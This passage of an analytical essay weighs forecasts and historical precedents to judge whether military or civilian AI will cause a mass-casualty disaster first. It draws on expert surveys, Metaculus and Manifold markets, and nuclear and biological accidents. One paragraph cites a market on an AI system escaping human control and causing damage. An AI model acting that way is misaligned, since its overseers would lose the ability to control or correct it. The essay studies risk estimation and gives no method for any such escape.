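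For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert thought that certain AI milestones would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. That increase amounts to one extra epidemic about every 83 years on average, so military AI would have to cause a disaster that deadly more often than that to be more likely to do so first.

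A forecaster who excludes deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a commercial chatbot to plan an epidemic, should use a much lower rate for civilian AI here.

### Nuclear and biological precedents

Nuclear and biological accidents seem to show that the military tends to fail first. In September 1957, a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed at Mayak, a Soviet plant that made plutonium for bombs. Contamination drove more than 10,000 people from their homes. The best-known civilian nuclear accidents came decades later, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people.

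The military had a nuclear accident before the civilian sector did partly because it had most of the dangerous equipment. By 1957 armed forces had been producing plutonium for more than a decade, while civilian nuclear power had barely begun. Civilians have the head start in most uses of AI, so by the same reasoning a civilian disaster would be more likely to come first.

Whether the biological example supports the argument depends on which accidents count. In 1930, doctors in Lübeck, Germany, gave newborns a tuberculosis vaccine contaminated with virulent bacteria, and more than 70 of the newborns died. If vaccine accidents count, civilian biology caused a disaster of similar size 49 years before Sverdlovsk.

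Steam power, unlike nuclear power, suggests that civilian use of a technology may cause serious harm first. In 1838, when commercial steamboats were far more common than steam warships, the boilers of the riverboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed more than 100 people. Steam may be a better parallel for AI, which also spread through commerce, but people can find historical parallels to support either conclusion.

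A short list of examples would prove little even if it were chosen honestly. If the military and civilian sectors were equally likely to fail first in any technology, the military would come first in both of two technologies 25% of the time, and in at least four out of five 19% of the time. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected comparison groups for estimating the risk of an AI disaster, found dozens or hundreds to choose from, and gave some of them less weight on the basis of intuition. If even a systematic review relies on intuition, two Soviet accidents should barely change the estimate.

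The accidents are better evidence about when harm is recognized. Soviet officials did not publicly acknowledge the Mayak explosion until 1989, and they blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat for more than a decade.

### Forecasts and expert surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest of any published forecast to comparing the sectors. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely an "AI-driven event" was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) 70%, and the general public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters saw a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

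Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. This is modest evidence against the prediction about military AI. The forecasters answered after Minab but before Bloomberg's September report on Maven's role, and most of them evidently did not think the strike had already settled the question. They may have had the $100 billion in mind as much as the 50 deaths.

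Forecasts on prediction sites are higher for similar events. One Metaculus question is whether "an event precipitated by AI malfunction" will cause "at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1B 2021 USD in economic damage" before 2032. In November 2025, Metaculus users put the probability at 80%. They put it at 40% for a version with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, up from 25% in October 2024, when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) cited it. Both questions exclude events caused by human orders or negligence, which would rule out many military cases.

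Both figures predate Minab, and there is little record by which to judge them. One related Metaculus question that has closed, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether an AI cyberattack would be blamed for such a disaster before 2025. Users gave it a 1% chance and it did not happen, but one correct forecast about such an unlikely event is very little evidence of how reliable the two figures are.

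In Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, traders bet on whether a system that has escaped human control will cause more than $100 million in damage during 2026. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035* requires AI to be "a primary cause of those deaths", and had only six traders.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" by 2030 at 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and at 12% if they add practical, affordable ones. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

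| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI malfunction, 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% | November 2025 |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% | November 2025 |
| Manifold | $1 billion in losses, with each death counted as $10 million | By the end of 2026 | 25% | October 2025 |
| Manifold | The same | By the end of 2030 | 71% | October 2025 |
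| Manifold | AI blamed for 1,000 deaths | By the end of 2035 | 73% | February 2026 |
| Manifold | Loss of control, over $100 million | During 2026 | 25% | May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | By the end of 2050 | 62% | May to June 2026 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks | 2025 to 2030 | 21% | Late 2025 |

Converted to hazard rates, the 80% on Metaculus implies about 0.26 disasters a year, and Manifold's prices for 2026 to 2030 imply about 0.23. The institute's experts gave 62% × 25%, or roughly 16%, by 2031, which implies 0.03 or 0.04 a year. Their death threshold was lower than Metaculus's, so that cannot explain their lower rate. Either Metaculus users mainly expect disasters that are expensive but fall below the institute's $100 billion threshold, or the two groups disagree about the risk.

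Saeri and colleagues' figure is hard to reconcile with the institute's. Their experts gave a far worse outcome, from a single category of risk, a higher probability by 2030 than the institute's experts gave an event with 50 deaths by 2031. Including damage to institutions may explain part of the difference. The experts also rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, but vulnerability there means exposure to harm, and a military can suffer an AI-enabled cyberattack without having caused one. The risk category combines autonomous weapons with criminal malware, so its 21% figure cannot be split between military and civilian AI.

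The probabilities for different risks also cannot be added up. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 would be at least 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not estimate a combined chance.

Small prediction markets deserve even less trust. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that Manifold traders gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance to one with at least 1,000. The first probability can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

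Almost all these forecasts estimate something like the total rate, *m* + *c*, but which sector has the first disaster depends on the ratio of *m* to *c*. Even if Metaculus's 80% is exactly right, the chance that a military disaster comes first could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Forecasting sites could easily fix this by asking the same question separately for each sector.

### Common mistakes

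A forecaster might change the definition of AI-caused harm midway, for example by counting Minab because staff used Maven, but excluding a civilian blackout because an engineer approved the AI's plan. This applies a looser test of causation to military AI than to civilian AI.

Multiplying the number of dangerous uses per year by the chance that each one leads to a disaster gives a better estimate of a sector's risk than counting deployments or users. For the military, the dangerous uses are strikes and hours in automatic mode. For civilian AI, they are actions by systems that control vehicles, power lines or hospital equipment. Counting deployments can mislead because a hundred air-defence batteries in manual mode may create less risk of an automated error than one in automatic mode beside a busy air route. Counting the users of Maven or civilian AI has the same flaw, because the totals include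 many uses that cannot kill anyone.

A forecaster who applies a US rule to every army can underestimate the military's chance of coming first. Suppose American forces account for half of a military rate of 0.3, and a new US rule halves their contribution. The worldwide military rate falls to 0.225, and the military's chance of coming first falls from 60% to 53%. Applying the rule to every army would lower the estimate to 43%. Other countries have their own aims. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, telling the Guardian that "we strive for full autonomy". It also cites a September 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, which found that none of the countries leading the development of autonomous weapons had adopted substantive, binding rules on them.
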